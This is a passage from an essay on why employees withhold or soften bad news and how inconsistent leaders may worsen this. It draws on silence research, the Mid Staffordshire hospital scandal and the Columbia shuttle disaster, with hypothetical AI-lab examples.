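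Mutual discipline is also fragile. Suppose the executive gains one fixed amount from a relaxed safety team and another from a confident sales team, whether or not the date is firm. Then the two conditions hold together only if those amounts are equal. Otherwise the executive tells everyone the story that brings the larger gain. Opposite temptations keep a speaker honest in public only if what the speaker wants people to do depends enough on the truth.

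In this model, nobody is deceived, because the teams know the executive's incentives and ignore statements they cannot trust. They also ignore true statements, however, and so lose the information that an honest conversation would have given them. Real employees often do not know what an executive has promised elsewhere and can be deceived, which makes private contradictions more dangerous than the model implies. The model also leaves out reputation, which might keep a leader honest over the years, and documents, such as a signed launch plan, that the safety team could check instead of relying on anyone's word.

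Later work supports the basic idea but also limits it. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran a version of the game in a laboratory. More information reached listeners in games where the theory allowed honest communication, and adding a second audience changed what the speaker communicated to the first. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) uses a more general model and finds that a speaker who can inform both listeners privately can also inform them publicly. However, McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) allowed three kinds of speaker instead of two and found cases in which private talk was informative but no public statement was credible.

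Farrell and Gibbons also show why a leader might choose to tell nobody anything. They imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay if she thinks she has an even chance, but the loser will leave once she knows she has lost. The boss wants to keep both, so he reveals nothing about the choice, even if an honest announcement would be believed. He may refuse to speak in public but still be happy to talk to each candidate alone, though neither can learn anything from these conversations. An executive who wants to keep both a cautious head of safety and an impatient head of product until after the launch is in much the same position.

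## Research on how employees withhold or soften bad news

An AI researcher who broke a model's safeguards in three of twenty attempts has to tell her team lead, who tells the advisory panel, which tells the chief executive, who tells the board. If an awkward detail has a 90% chance of being passed on at each of these four steps, it has only about a 66% chance of reaching the board. Psychologists and management scholars have studied such reporting since the 1960s and have found that people hold back bad news even when they have no boss to fear.

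### Telling the person it affects

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. While they worked, the participants heard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately. Some heard that there was very good news for him, and others that there was very bad news. An actor playing Lester then came in. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told him he had a message. When the news was good, 82% told him so, but when it was bad only 26% did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

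Rosen and Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Almost all participants delivered a message, but most of those with bad news left out what made it important.

In a 1972 follow-up, a participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, the news arrived, and one of them came back. When the actor who wasn't expecting news returned, 85% of participants told him whether it was good or bad. When the actor who was expecting it returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. At an AI lab, the researcher would find it easy to tell a friend on another team about the biology flaw, and hardest to tell the head of product, whose launch it may delay.

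Psychologists disagree about whether people keep quiet to protect themselves or the listener. The Decision Lab describes an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson in which participants gave a test-taker good or bad results. Participants who thought the test-taker could see them were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones. Those who thought they were out of sight delivered both at the same speed, which suggests that participants hesitated mostly to appear reluctant.

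Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found the opposite. He asked students to imagine that they alone knew whether a close friend had passed an exam, and analyzed 309 of their answers. Average reluctance to tell the friend was 5.4 out of 7 for a fail and 2.3 for a pass. Fear of distressing the friend predicted this reluctance much better than fear of being blamed (standardized coefficients of .79 and .12). Both results may be right, because Bond and Anderson timed people's behavior in front of someone who was not a friend, while Dibble asked about imagined feelings towards a friend. Most employees' relationship with their boss falls between these two cases.

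People also soften bad news by casting doubt on it. For his dissertation, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) had 165 participants tell a friend or a stranger that person's score on a fake test. Participants with low scores to report waited longer before speaking, to friends and strangers alike, and only they questioned whether the test was valid. Employees at an AI lab could easily do the same, because it is nearly always possible to argue that a safety test was unrealistic.

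Employees may be more likely to pass on bad news when they have a clear duty to report it. Head and colleagues asked students playing middle managers to pass on a vice president's budget decisions. When the news was bad, the students chose a face-to-face meeting significantly more often than a phone call or memo. However, the news was travelling down a hierarchy and the students were required to deliver it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have volunteered it. A formal document such as OpenAI's Safeguards Report creates a similar duty, although its writers can still choose mild wording.

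### Telling the boss

Bad news is harder to deliver to someone who controls your career. William Read tested this in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) with 52 pairs of managers from three large companies, each pair a superior and a subordinate. He asked both how difficult various problems in the subordinate's job were, and treated disagreement as a sign that the subordinate had not kept the superior informed. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed, though the link was weaker among subordinates who trusted their superior. Read did not observe any conversations, so some superiors may have heard about the problems and not taken them in.

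*Failures in Upward Communication in Organizations* (1974), a survey by Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly, examined the same three influences: a subordinate's lack of trust in the superior, the superior's power over the subordinate's future, and the subordinate's ambition. Trust had the strongest association with open communication. Their *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974) reported three laboratory experiments in which participants chose which information to send to other members of a simulated organization. Participants tended to send favorable information upward and hold back unfavorable information, and they filtered more when they distrusted the receiver. Because the experimenters varied trust, this is better evidence than Read's that distrust causes filtering, though the participants had no real jobs to lose.

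In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) reviewed this work and concluded that employees seem most likely to filter information when they are ambitious and distrust their supervisor. They also warned that the evidence is inconsistent.

Bad news can change as it moves up a hierarchy without anyone suppressing it entirely. *Distortion of Communication in Hierarchical Relationships* (Fulk and Mani, 1986) distinguishes four kinds of distortion. In the AI example, the team lead might, without saying anything false, pass on only some of the researcher's findings (gatekeeping), emphasize the seventeen attempts that failed (summarization), or hold back the wording that worked (withholding). The team lead might also change the number of successes (general distortion), which would require a false statement.

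Fulk and Mani surveyed more than 300 clerical and managerial employees of a public utility, promising them anonymity. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive reported less distortion, especially less gatekeeping. Those who were unsure what their role required reported more distortion. This second finding is particularly relevant to inconsistent leaders, who may cause that uncertainty.

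### Why a low error count can mislead

Amy Edmondson's 1996 finding resembles the earlier example of a candid ward that looked worse than a silent one. She expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, an online summary of Edmondson's paper, describes how investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting errors that harmed patients and those that could have. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Investigators detected more errors in units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of .74.

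Edmondson found that hospital units with better managers had higher recorded error rates. She thought it more likely that staff in these units hid fewer mistakes than that they were more careless. Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain the pattern. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the staff survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the ranking by error rate, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

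The best clue that better-led units reported more errors, rather than making more, is how the errors came to light. Coaching correlated at .79 with errors that investigators knew about only because someone volunteered a report, but at .31 with errors that also turned up in the charts. If better-led units were simply more careless, the two correlations should have been about equal. With only eight units, however, the difference could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they let others find. Leroy and colleagues' later study of Belgian nursing teams also supports the reporting explanation.

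Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes how the units differed. In the more open ones, nurse managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. In a punitive one, a nurse who had made an error felt she was being treated like a naughty two-year-old. Edmondson called this "very much a local phenomenon" that varies between groups of four to twenty people in the same hospital.

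### How silence spreads

Individual reluctance only partly explains why a whole department keeps quiet. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken attributed the problem to managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to make decisions centrally and give staff few ways to comment on them. Employees then compare experiences, and a climate of silence develops. Morrison and Milliken did not test this theory in the paper.

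Three years later, Milliken and colleagues looked for signs of the process by interviewing 40 full-time employees who were also studying part-time for business degrees. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking to their superiors. Fourteen felt unable to discuss problems with how the organization worked or to suggest improvements. One man at a nonprofit said that staff generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process.

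Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues were uncomfortable raising the same issue. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own experience, and others from watching what happened to someone else. A woman at a financial firm knew that a colleague had raised a problem with the boss, who answered that the colleague had got what they deserved. She concluded that speaking up would achieve nothing and damage her reputation.

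The study shows how easily one dismissive answer can silence people who were not there to hear it. But the interviewees were a few young volunteers recalling past events, so the study cannot establish how much information organizations lose.

Senior managers may not notice that employees are withholding or softening bad news. Tourish and Robson surveyed 146 staff at a health care organization, interviewed 15 in detail and held six focus groups. Staff rarely gave senior managers informal feedback, and when they did, it was too favorable. The managers were unaware of this.

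### Fear and futility

A promise not to punish anyone may help employees who keep quiet out of fear, but those who think speaking up is pointless need to see that a report can change a decision. Milliken and colleagues recorded both motives, along with a third that is easily overlooked. The table converts their percentages into numbers of people.

| Reason for keeping quiet | People who gave it, out of 40 | Motive |
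|---|---|---|
| Being labelled or viewed negatively, for instance as a troublemaker | 12 | Fear |
| Damaging a relationship | 11 | Fear |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 10 | Futility |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 | Fear |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 8 | Concern for others |

Because people could give several reasons, the number who mentioned at least one of the three fears is somewhere between 12 and 32. Ten mentioned futility, so fear seems to have been at least as common as futility in this group. SIOP, by contrast, cites evidence that apathy is the more common reason. The fears were more often about reputation and relationships than about formal punishment. A rule against retaliation can stop a manager from firing an AI researcher, but her colleagues may still think she is difficult.

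For *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), James Detert and Ethan Burris studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees suggested more improvements when they saw their manager as open to ideas. Psychological safety, the belief that it is safe to speak up, helped to explain this link, which was more consistent than the link between inspiring leadership and speaking up. The manager's behavior mattered most to the best-performing employees, so a manager who seems closed to ideas may lose the most useful information first. But suggesting a better way to run a restaurant is less risky than trying to stop a product launch, so the results may not carry over to AI labs.

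Employees can be afraid to speak up without having had a bad experience with their current boss. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson identified five beliefs across four studies that people take for granted: that criticizing a process will offend the boss who created it, that one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, that one should not go over the boss's head, that one should not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms careers. These beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers controlled for other features of the employees and their workplaces.

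The belief about solid data could easily delay the AI researcher. After three successes in twenty attempts, she may run another hundred before telling anyone, and the company may have released the model by then. Such beliefs are also hard to correct, because someone who stays silent for fear of the consequences never finds out whether the fear was justified.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) pooled 162 papers in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* to compare fear and futility. They found a correlation of only −.15 between how much people speak up and how much they hold back. Over several months, the same person can raise many concerns and hide many others, even though on any one issue they either speak or stay silent. An executive therefore cannot assume that an outspoken safety team is telling her everything.

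Voice and silence also had different predictors. According to a summary by Psych Safety, employees' belief that they could make a difference accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the researchers' model could predict, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and belief in making a difference for 11%. These percentages are shares of the variation the model could predict, not of the total variation. The researchers found the same pattern in a six-month study with repeated surveys, where earlier beliefs predicted later behavior but not the reverse.

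A sense of futility thus seems mainly to make people volunteer less information, while fear mainly makes them deliberately hide more. This is only a tendency, since ten of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees gave futility as a reason for silence. Part of the difference may come from how questionnaires define silence. *When is silence golden*, a 2022 meta-analysis covering 168 samples, found a similar division between the predictors of voice and silence, but the links varied with the form of silence.

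### Silence under consistent leaders

Much of this silence can occur without an inconsistent leader. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, people who found the cards returned fewer with bad news than with good news, but only when the message was important. They did this even though they did not know the recipients and had no careers to protect.

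Career incentives also give employees reason to keep quiet, even when a leader applies them consistently. A research engineer told Milliken and colleagues it was very clear that "employees who are rewarded are the ones who go along with ...". He understood what his superiors wanted, and more consistency from them would only have given him more reason to agree.

Rank has its own effect on whether employees speak up. Thirteen of the 40 interviewees mentioned personal circumstances such as inexperience or a short time in the job, and twelve mentioned a hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture. *Speaking up, falling silent* (Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck, 2026) examines how gender and occupational role affect the part that voice and silence play in a toxic culture at a technology company. It recommends tackling systemic inequality, which could persist even if a leader kept every promise.

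Politeness can keep people from speaking up even on friendly teams. In NHH's *Years together don’t make speaking up easier* (2026), the Norwegian researcher Bård Fyhn argues that many leaders mistake psychological safety for a pleasant atmosphere, and that people who want to be liked then avoid speaking up. He considers this especially common in Norway. A team this polite could be as badly informed as one that fears its boss.

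Senior managers' conduct cannot explain all the differences in openness that Edmondson found. Her eight units came from only two hospitals, so some units under the same senior managers must have differed. But in research covered by Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) found that employees' willingness to speak also depended on skip-level leaders (managers two or more levels above them).

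Employees commonly withhold bad news because of hierarchy, ambition and politeness, which exist in nearly every company. An investigator who finds an unsent warning at an AI company should therefore not assume that a two-faced executive was responsible. These common causes do not settle whether an inconsistent leader makes the problem worse.

### What inconsistency could add

The best-supported possibility is that inconsistency reduces trust, which leads people to filter more of what they report. Behavioral integrity correlates strongly with trust (.78), and Roberts and O'Reilly's experiments suggest that distrust increases filtering. Together, these findings don't establish that inconsistency increases filtering, because the part of trust that comes from integrity may not be the part that affects filtering. If trust and filtering correlated at −.30, for example, the correlation between integrity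 and filtering could mathematically be anything from −.83 to +.36. A negative correlation is much more plausible, but researchers would have to measure it.

Inconsistency could also increase fear or a sense of futility, depending on which promises the leader breaks. An executive who says that bad news is welcome and then snaps at the person who brings it gives staff a reason to hide things. One who listens warmly, promises to act and never does gives them a reason to stop speaking up. If Sherf and colleagues are right, the first executive's staff will mostly hide more, and the second's will mostly speak up less. Fear and futility can also overlap. A woman at an advertising firm told Milliken and colleagues that she had seen people savaged for bringing up promises the company never kept.

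Unpredictability may be harmful in itself. *Is Consistently Unfair Better than Sporadically Unfair?* (2017), by Fadel Matta and colleagues, reported a laboratory experiment in which people who were treated fairly at some times and unfairly at others showed more physiological stress than people who were always treated unfairly. This separates the effect of a leader's inconsistency from that of harshness, which is hard to do with surveys of trust. However, the researchers measured stress, not whether anyone kept quiet.

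*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi et al., 2025) combined 84 studies of 34,975 people and found that people with more burnout tended to speak up less and stay silent more, with an overall correlation of .36. Burnout might lead to silence because exhausted people may not have the energy for a difficult conversation, but hiding a serious concern may also cause exhaustion.

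None of the studies described here isolates the effect of a leader's inconsistency on employees' silence. The surveys of nurses by Halbesleben and colleagues come closest, but they did not cover contradictory messages. A direct test would compare steady and unpredictable leaders who are equally welcoming on average, and count the problems that their staff know about but do not report. To study contradictory messages, researchers would also need to compare teams that have discovered the contradiction with teams that have not.

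## Mid Staffordshire hospital, 2005 to 2009

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands went without food, water, pain relief and clean sheets. The Mid Staffordshire trust ran the hospital. Trusts are public bodies, each with its own board, that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). Staff had been reporting danger for years, but the hospital's directors believed that care was at least adequate.

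Three official investigations later traced what happened to those reports. The Healthcare Commission, then the health service's regulator, interviewed more than 300 people for its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009). The barrister Robert Francis took evidence in private from patients, staff and directors for his *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010). He then led a public inquiry, which reported in 2013 on why outside bodies had missed the failings.

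### Savings, targets and foundation status

In the financial year 2006/07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover. It cut more than 150 posts and significantly reduced the number of nurses, although it already had comparatively few staff. It was also trying to meet a national target of dealing with every emergency patient within four hours, and preparing to apply for foundation status, which would give it more independence from government. Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, granted that status in February 2008.

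None of these aims required unsafe care. Government guidance said the four-hour target must not jeopardize the quality of treatment, and the trust's chair hoped applying for foundation status would force the trust to fix its weak oversight systems. But the Healthcare Commission concluded that foundation status had become the top priority. The trust declared a surplus for 2006/07 but did not restore the nursing posts it had cut.

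A new director of nursing saw in December 2006 that the trust needed to review its staffing. The review took until March 2008 and showed that the trust had been short of nurses even before the cuts. The board agreed to pay for more nurses only after it knew the Commission was going to investigate.

### What each audience heard

| Audience | What leaders told them | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
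| All staff, in the whistleblowing policy | The board would take every concern seriously and protect those who raised one | Managers gave little protection to a nurse who used the policy |
| Emergency staff, by their own account | Missing the four-hour target could cost them their jobs | Staff made decisions about patients that had nothing to do with the patients' welfare |
| The board | The staff cuts were safe | The risk assessment was superficial |
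| Monitor | The trust provided "a very good quality of care" | Emergency care was deficient at almost every stage |
| The Healthcare Commission | High death rates reflected errors in coding patients' records | The trust could not support this, and patients' notes revealed poor care |
| The public | Nothing about an outbreak of the infection *C. difficile* in 2006 | Infection rates stayed high all year |

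Several of these statements were wrong, but that doesn't make them inconsistent messages in the sense used here. Most of the directors who told Monitor that care was very good seem to have believed it. Francis blamed the board's profound misunderstanding of its responsibilities and rejected the idea that it had set out to deceive anyone. But he also found that the chair and the other non-executive directors (the part-time members who are supposed to challenge the managers) knew of serious deficiencies in parts of the trust.

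The clearest mismatch was between what the leaders said and what they did. The trust put up posters about its whistleblowing policy and gave every employee a card explaining whom to contact. Directors also welcomed staff's concerns about a plan to reorganize the wards but did not address them.

It is less clear what message managers gave staff about targets. The chief operating officer told Francis that patients should get the right treatment even at the expense of the target. She also said that missing targets was "a sacking offence", though she later explained that she meant for board members. An emergency doctor described nurses coming out of meetings in tears several times a week because managers had told them that missed targets put their jobs at risk. One nurse accused the chief operating officer of frightening people, which the officer denied. Francis concluded that staff did believe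 their jobs were in danger, whatever their managers had intended.

### The forms about staffing

Nurses could officially report danger by filing an incident form. In a little over three years, staff on three medical wards filed 515 of these forms, and about 190 of them (37%) mentioned a shortage of staff. That is just over one warning a week from wards where patients later described some of the worst neglect.

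Each form went to the nurse's line manager and then to an office that logged it on a computer. Staff heard nothing back, and several told Francis that the forms seemed to vanish into a black hole. The trust did not start looking for trends until 2007, and it did not know that staffing reports from these wards had risen until the Commission found the increase. Nobody had added up the individual warnings, and the board and its risk committees rarely considered the problems they described.

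Some managers also discouraged the reports. A nurse recalled a matron saying that anyone with time to fill in a form did not need more staff. The deputy director of clinical standards had heard that, before her time, managers told staff not to report understaffing. She described general apathy about reporting in the emergency department, where staff no longer saw the point of it.

### A warning that reached the chief executive

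In July 2005 a nurse and a healthcare assistant formally complained about Ward 3 under the whistleblowing policy. Both later left the hospital. The acting chief executive and the chair commissioned an outside clinician to investigate. Within weeks she reported convincing evidence that nurses were failing to change dressings systematically, that patients were not always properly clean, and that staff at every level were confused about who was responsible for nursing care. She blamed weak oversight across the trust as well as on the ward, and recommended that a board member take charge of preventing pressure sores.

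The acting chief executive handed the report to his successor, and the chair also received a copy. She told Francis that she would have expected to pass it to the chief executive and the head of nursing, and that a ward-level matter would not normally come to the board. The investigator received a letter of thanks, but Francis found no sign that the board ever discussed the report and concluded that nobody had taken effective action.

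She believed other staff would have joined the complaint but backed out for fear of the consequences. Even so, two people had spoken up, and an expert had confirmed much of what they said, three years before the Commission's investigation. If more ward staff had spoken up, the people at the top might still have handled the report the same way.

### The nurse who refused to change the times

In October 2007 an emergency nurse told a senior colleague that several patients had waited more than four hours. By her account, two senior nurses told her to lie about it. She refused and complained to the trust, alleging that staff habitually entered false times and sometimes altered what doctors had written. She admitted to Francis that she would probably have changed a time by five or ten minutes herself if a patient was only waiting for a porter.

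The trust suspended both senior nurses and asked a manager from the surgical division to investigate. The nurse who faced the main allegation denied falsifying records or telling others to, but accepted that she might have made a flippant comment. The manager thought the nurse had not meant the remark literally and found no false times from that afternoon, so she concluded that there was no case to answer. But she warned that the practice might be endemic.

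A second investigator, from outside the trust, looked into wider complaints of bullying. The interview notes seemed to support the claim that staff had been told to lie. According to one account, staff moved patients to another unit "on paper but not in reality" to end their recorded wait. The trust never gave Francis this investigator's report.

Nobody ordered a general audit of the waiting-time records. Both senior nurses returned to the emergency department, and the nurse who had complained left the trust. The nurse who left said the manager who brought them back had explained that waiting times had gone "through the roof" without them. The chief operating officer told Francis she was not sure anyone had raised the matter as whistleblowing.

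If the nurse was right, the board was overseeing the emergency department using figures that staff had altered to make the department look better. One non-executive director told Francis that the board asked questions every time the department missed the target. These questions were reasonable, but they gave frightened staff another reason to hide the next miss.

### The doctors' concerns

Emergency doctors asked for more staff throughout this period. A senior consultant told Francis that he and his colleagues had written papers for three directorates in turn, setting out what they needed to be safe. Between 2002 and 2007 the trust moved the department between directorates three times and gave it four different managers, so each request started again with someone new. By late 2006 the department had only two consultants, and a government-commissioned review later recommended six. The senior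 consultant protested to divisional managers, who he said ignored him.

Surgeons' concerns got further. After a consultant complained repeatedly about a colleague, the medical director asked the Royal College of Surgeons to review the department. In October 2007 its reviewers called the department "somewhat dysfunctional" and warned that it would disintegrate further without urgent action. The trust arranged psychological profiling for the surgeons involved, then apparently did nothing more until two serious incidents in 2009.

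Another consultant wrote to a parliamentary committee in May 2008 that he had tried for many years to raise concerns. The trust suspended him on 30 March 2009 over an allegation that he had intimidated a colleague and a patient. A new medical director lifted the suspension eight days later because the statements did not justify it, though the trust continued to investigate his conduct. Francis made no finding that the trust had punished him for speaking, but thought the timing unfortunate. The Healthcare Commission (2009) published its report on 17 March, almost two weeks before the suspension rather than one day before, as Francis wrote, so the coincidence is somewhat less striking.

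In 2006 a young man died after the emergency department sent him home with an undiagnosed spleen injury. A consultant who reviewed the case wrote in a report for the coroner that proper assessment could have prevented the death. The trust's solicitor asked him to change the report, citing distress to the family and bad publicity. She denied trying to hide anything. Francis initially understood that the consultant had refused, but an apparently amended version was found later. Francis concluded that, whether or not the consultant had changed the report, the coroner never received his critical opinion.

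### Why nobody knows how many people died

The Healthcare Commission began investigating because of the trust's death rates. A standardized mortality ratio compares the number of deaths with the number a statistical model predicts from patients' age, sex, illness and other characteristics. A ratio of 100 means the two are equal. For adults admitted as emergencies, the trust's ratio was between 127 and 145 in the three years to 2007/08, which the Commission thought was unlikely to be due to chance.

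The Birmingham Post reported that between 400 and 1,200 more people had died than expected from 2005 to 2008. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) described failings that had "resulted in up to 1200 deaths". The second wording presents the difference between the hospital's recorded deaths and the number a model predicted as a count of people killed by bad care.

Suppose 1,270 patients die and the model predicts 1,000 deaths. The ratio is 127 and the excess is 270. Now suppose staff had failed to record some patients' other illnesses, and complete records would have raised the prediction to 1,100. The ratio falls to 115 and the excess to 170, although nobody's care has changed. The remaining 170 are not a count of avoidable deaths, because some of those patients may have been frailer than the records could show, and better care might have saved some of the 1,100 whose deaths the model predicted.

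Francis took advice from experts and concluded that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths. He also thought the figures made a serious investigation of care necessary. The trust's records had been poor, so its explanation was possible, but it put most of its effort into confirming that explanation when it should also have been closely examining care on the wards.

### How far conflicting messages were to blame

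Most of the direct harm had simpler causes. Francis attributed the poor care overwhelmingly to a lack of staff, the right skills and good leadership. A consultant described two nurses trying to do the work of six, and more consistent leaders would not have given those nurses time to answer the call bells.

Fear also came more from steady pressure than from contradictory messages. The health department and regional health bodies pressed the board to meet the waiting-time target, and the board pressed the emergency department. If managers had openly said that the target came before everything else, nurses would have had just as much reason to falsify the times. The solicitor's letter about the coroner's report fits the same pattern, since it was clear which version would suit the trust.

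Broken promises probably did some damage of their own. When a new chief executive wrote to staff in 2009 to say that nobody would face discipline for helping the inquiry, one nurse took the letter to mean the opposite. Only about 82 past and present staff contacted Francis, compared with 966 members of the public. Lost faith in management could explain this reaction, but so could a long history of bullying. The apathy about incident forms is stronger evidence, because the trust had promised to act on concerns and staff could see that it did not. The nursing-team study suggests that broken promises may also have made staff feel less safe admitting errors, since nurses in the study felt safer doing so with head nurses who followed their own rules.

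There is little sign that incompatible statements left different groups working from different assumptions. Executives disagreed about who had decided to replace many qualified nurses with healthcare assistants, but this suggests that responsibility was unclear. Francis did not find that one leader had told them different things. People also did not use unofficial channels to check what a leader had told someone else. The consultant wrote to Parliament because he thought his managers had not listened.

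The evidence is strongest for directors mistaking silence for good news. One non-executive director found it "astonishing" that no doctor or nurse had mentioned the problems in informal conversation. Another said he had no basis for challenging the executives because most of the news was good. But the board had done a lot to create this silence. From 2003 to 2006 it received no reports on complaints. Later reports put accounts of unfed patients and soiled beds into categories such as "communication". Directors still had a reason to ask more questions, because in a 2006 survey just 27% of employees said they would want to be patients at their own hospital, against 42% nationally.

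Directors were also reassured by outside inspections, which relied partly on information from the trust. The local body that paid for patients' care relied on the Commission's annual ratings, and in October 2007 the Commission rated the trust "good to fair". Each organization could treat another's confidence as independent evidence. According to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), the truth came out partly through the death rates but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital, led the group. One director said he had no idea of the scale of the problem until the group addressed a governors' meeting.

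### Freedom to Speak Up guardians

When Francis published the second inquiry in 2013, he made 290 recommendations and blamed a system that "ignored the warning signs" (*Press Statement*). The government then asked him to examine how the whole NHS treated staff who raised concerns. His 2015 review, *The Freedom to Speak Up*, found that NHS culture did not always support them, and that patients and workers suffered as a result. The review led to the creation of Freedom to Speak Up guardians, people in each organization whom staff can go to with a concern, and a National Guardian's Office to train and support the guardians. By May 2026 there were more than 1,500 guardians, according to the office's *Every Voice Counts* (2026).

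The annual NHS staff survey asks separately whether people feel safe to speak up and whether they expect any result. More than 760,000 people answered in autumn 2025, according to the NHS Staff Survey's *National Results*. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* gives these figures:

| Share of staff who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 61.83% | 60.29% |
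| Are confident their organization would address their concern | 49.51% | 47.59% |

At least one person in eight therefore felt safe to raise a concern but was not confident that it would do any good. A guardian can listen sympathetically to a nurse who asks for more staff, but cannot hire them. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports that about 30% of staff in community trusts did not say they felt safe, compared with 41% in trusts that run acute hospitals and almost 46% in ambulance trusts. Both national figures have changed little in five years. Confidence might have fallen further without guardians, and there is no similar group of trusts without them to compare, so the lack of change does not show that guardians are useless.

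The national office has now closed, as Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended in July 2025. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* set 1 July 2026 as the date when NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, would take over some of the office's work. NHS England now supports the guardians and provides their basic training. Trusts have more responsibility for their own arrangements, and the Care Quality Commission, the present regulator, oversees them. Guardians remain part of the standard NHS contract for 2026/27, as *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard Contract* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) confirmed.

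Experts quoted by the Health Service Journal (2026) warned that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. Guardians work inside the organizations that people complain about, and the national body they now turn to for help also manages the health service.

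## The space shuttle Columbia, 2003

Warnings at Stafford Hospital seldom reached the directors. At NASA, senior managers learned within a day that debris had hit the space shuttle Columbia, but two weeks later they let it return to Earth without having found out how badly it was damaged.

A piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the front edge of the left wing. The foam made a hole in the carbon panels that protected this edge from the heat of re-entry. On 1 February, hot air came through the hole and melted the wing from inside. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam.

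### Safety posters and a fixed deadline

NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble. Posters around its offices said "If it's not safe, say so". But a review team NASA appointed in 1999 warned that the workforce "has received a conflicting message", because the agency was cutting costs and staff while pressing for more flights. In 2000 NASA presented Congress with a program of safety upgrades for the shuttle, but few went ahead.

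Staff were also working to a deadline of 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was supposed to carry a section called Node 2 to the International Space Station. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing political support for it. Meeting the deadline meant launching ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, every month, and typically spent more than half their slides on how many spare days remained. By December 2002 they thought the launch would most probably happen between 19 March and 19 April, but they kept the February target.

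When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked whether the date had put undue pressure on people, several senior managers said definitely not. The workforce described considerable pressure, and some had begun to worry about safety. The board agreed with the workforce, though it acknowledged that ambitious schedules are often healthy and that the date had been realistic when NASA first approved it. The managers may have been sincere. Workers told the board that they were praised for each spare day they found, and that nobody wanted to be the one to say "We can't make that date". Managers who heard no such objection could easily conclude that the schedule was demanding but reasonable.

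### How foam became a maintenance problem

NASA's original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. But foam came off on most flights, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 gouges in their heat-resistant tiles. Technicians repaired the tiles and the shuttles flew again. Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the shuttle attached to the tank. The ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten.

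In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a chunk of this foam hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended calling it an In-Flight Anomaly, which normally meant the agency had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had given this label to every earlier foam loss it had noticed from the ramp. This time, a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, who managed the shuttle program, only asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. Their deadline was after the next launch, and it was later postponed until after Columbia's flight.

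At the review for that next launch, the tank's manager argued that foam had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. He also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam from the same area again at 1%, a tenth of the rate the board later calculated. The office had left out three earlier losses and assumed that the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, was as likely to lose it as the left-hand one.

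The reviewers called foam an "accepted risk" and cleared the flight. Dittemore and Linda Ham, who would lead the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight, both attended, and neither challenged the argument. In January, with Columbia in orbit, Ham emailed Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

### Three requests for pictures

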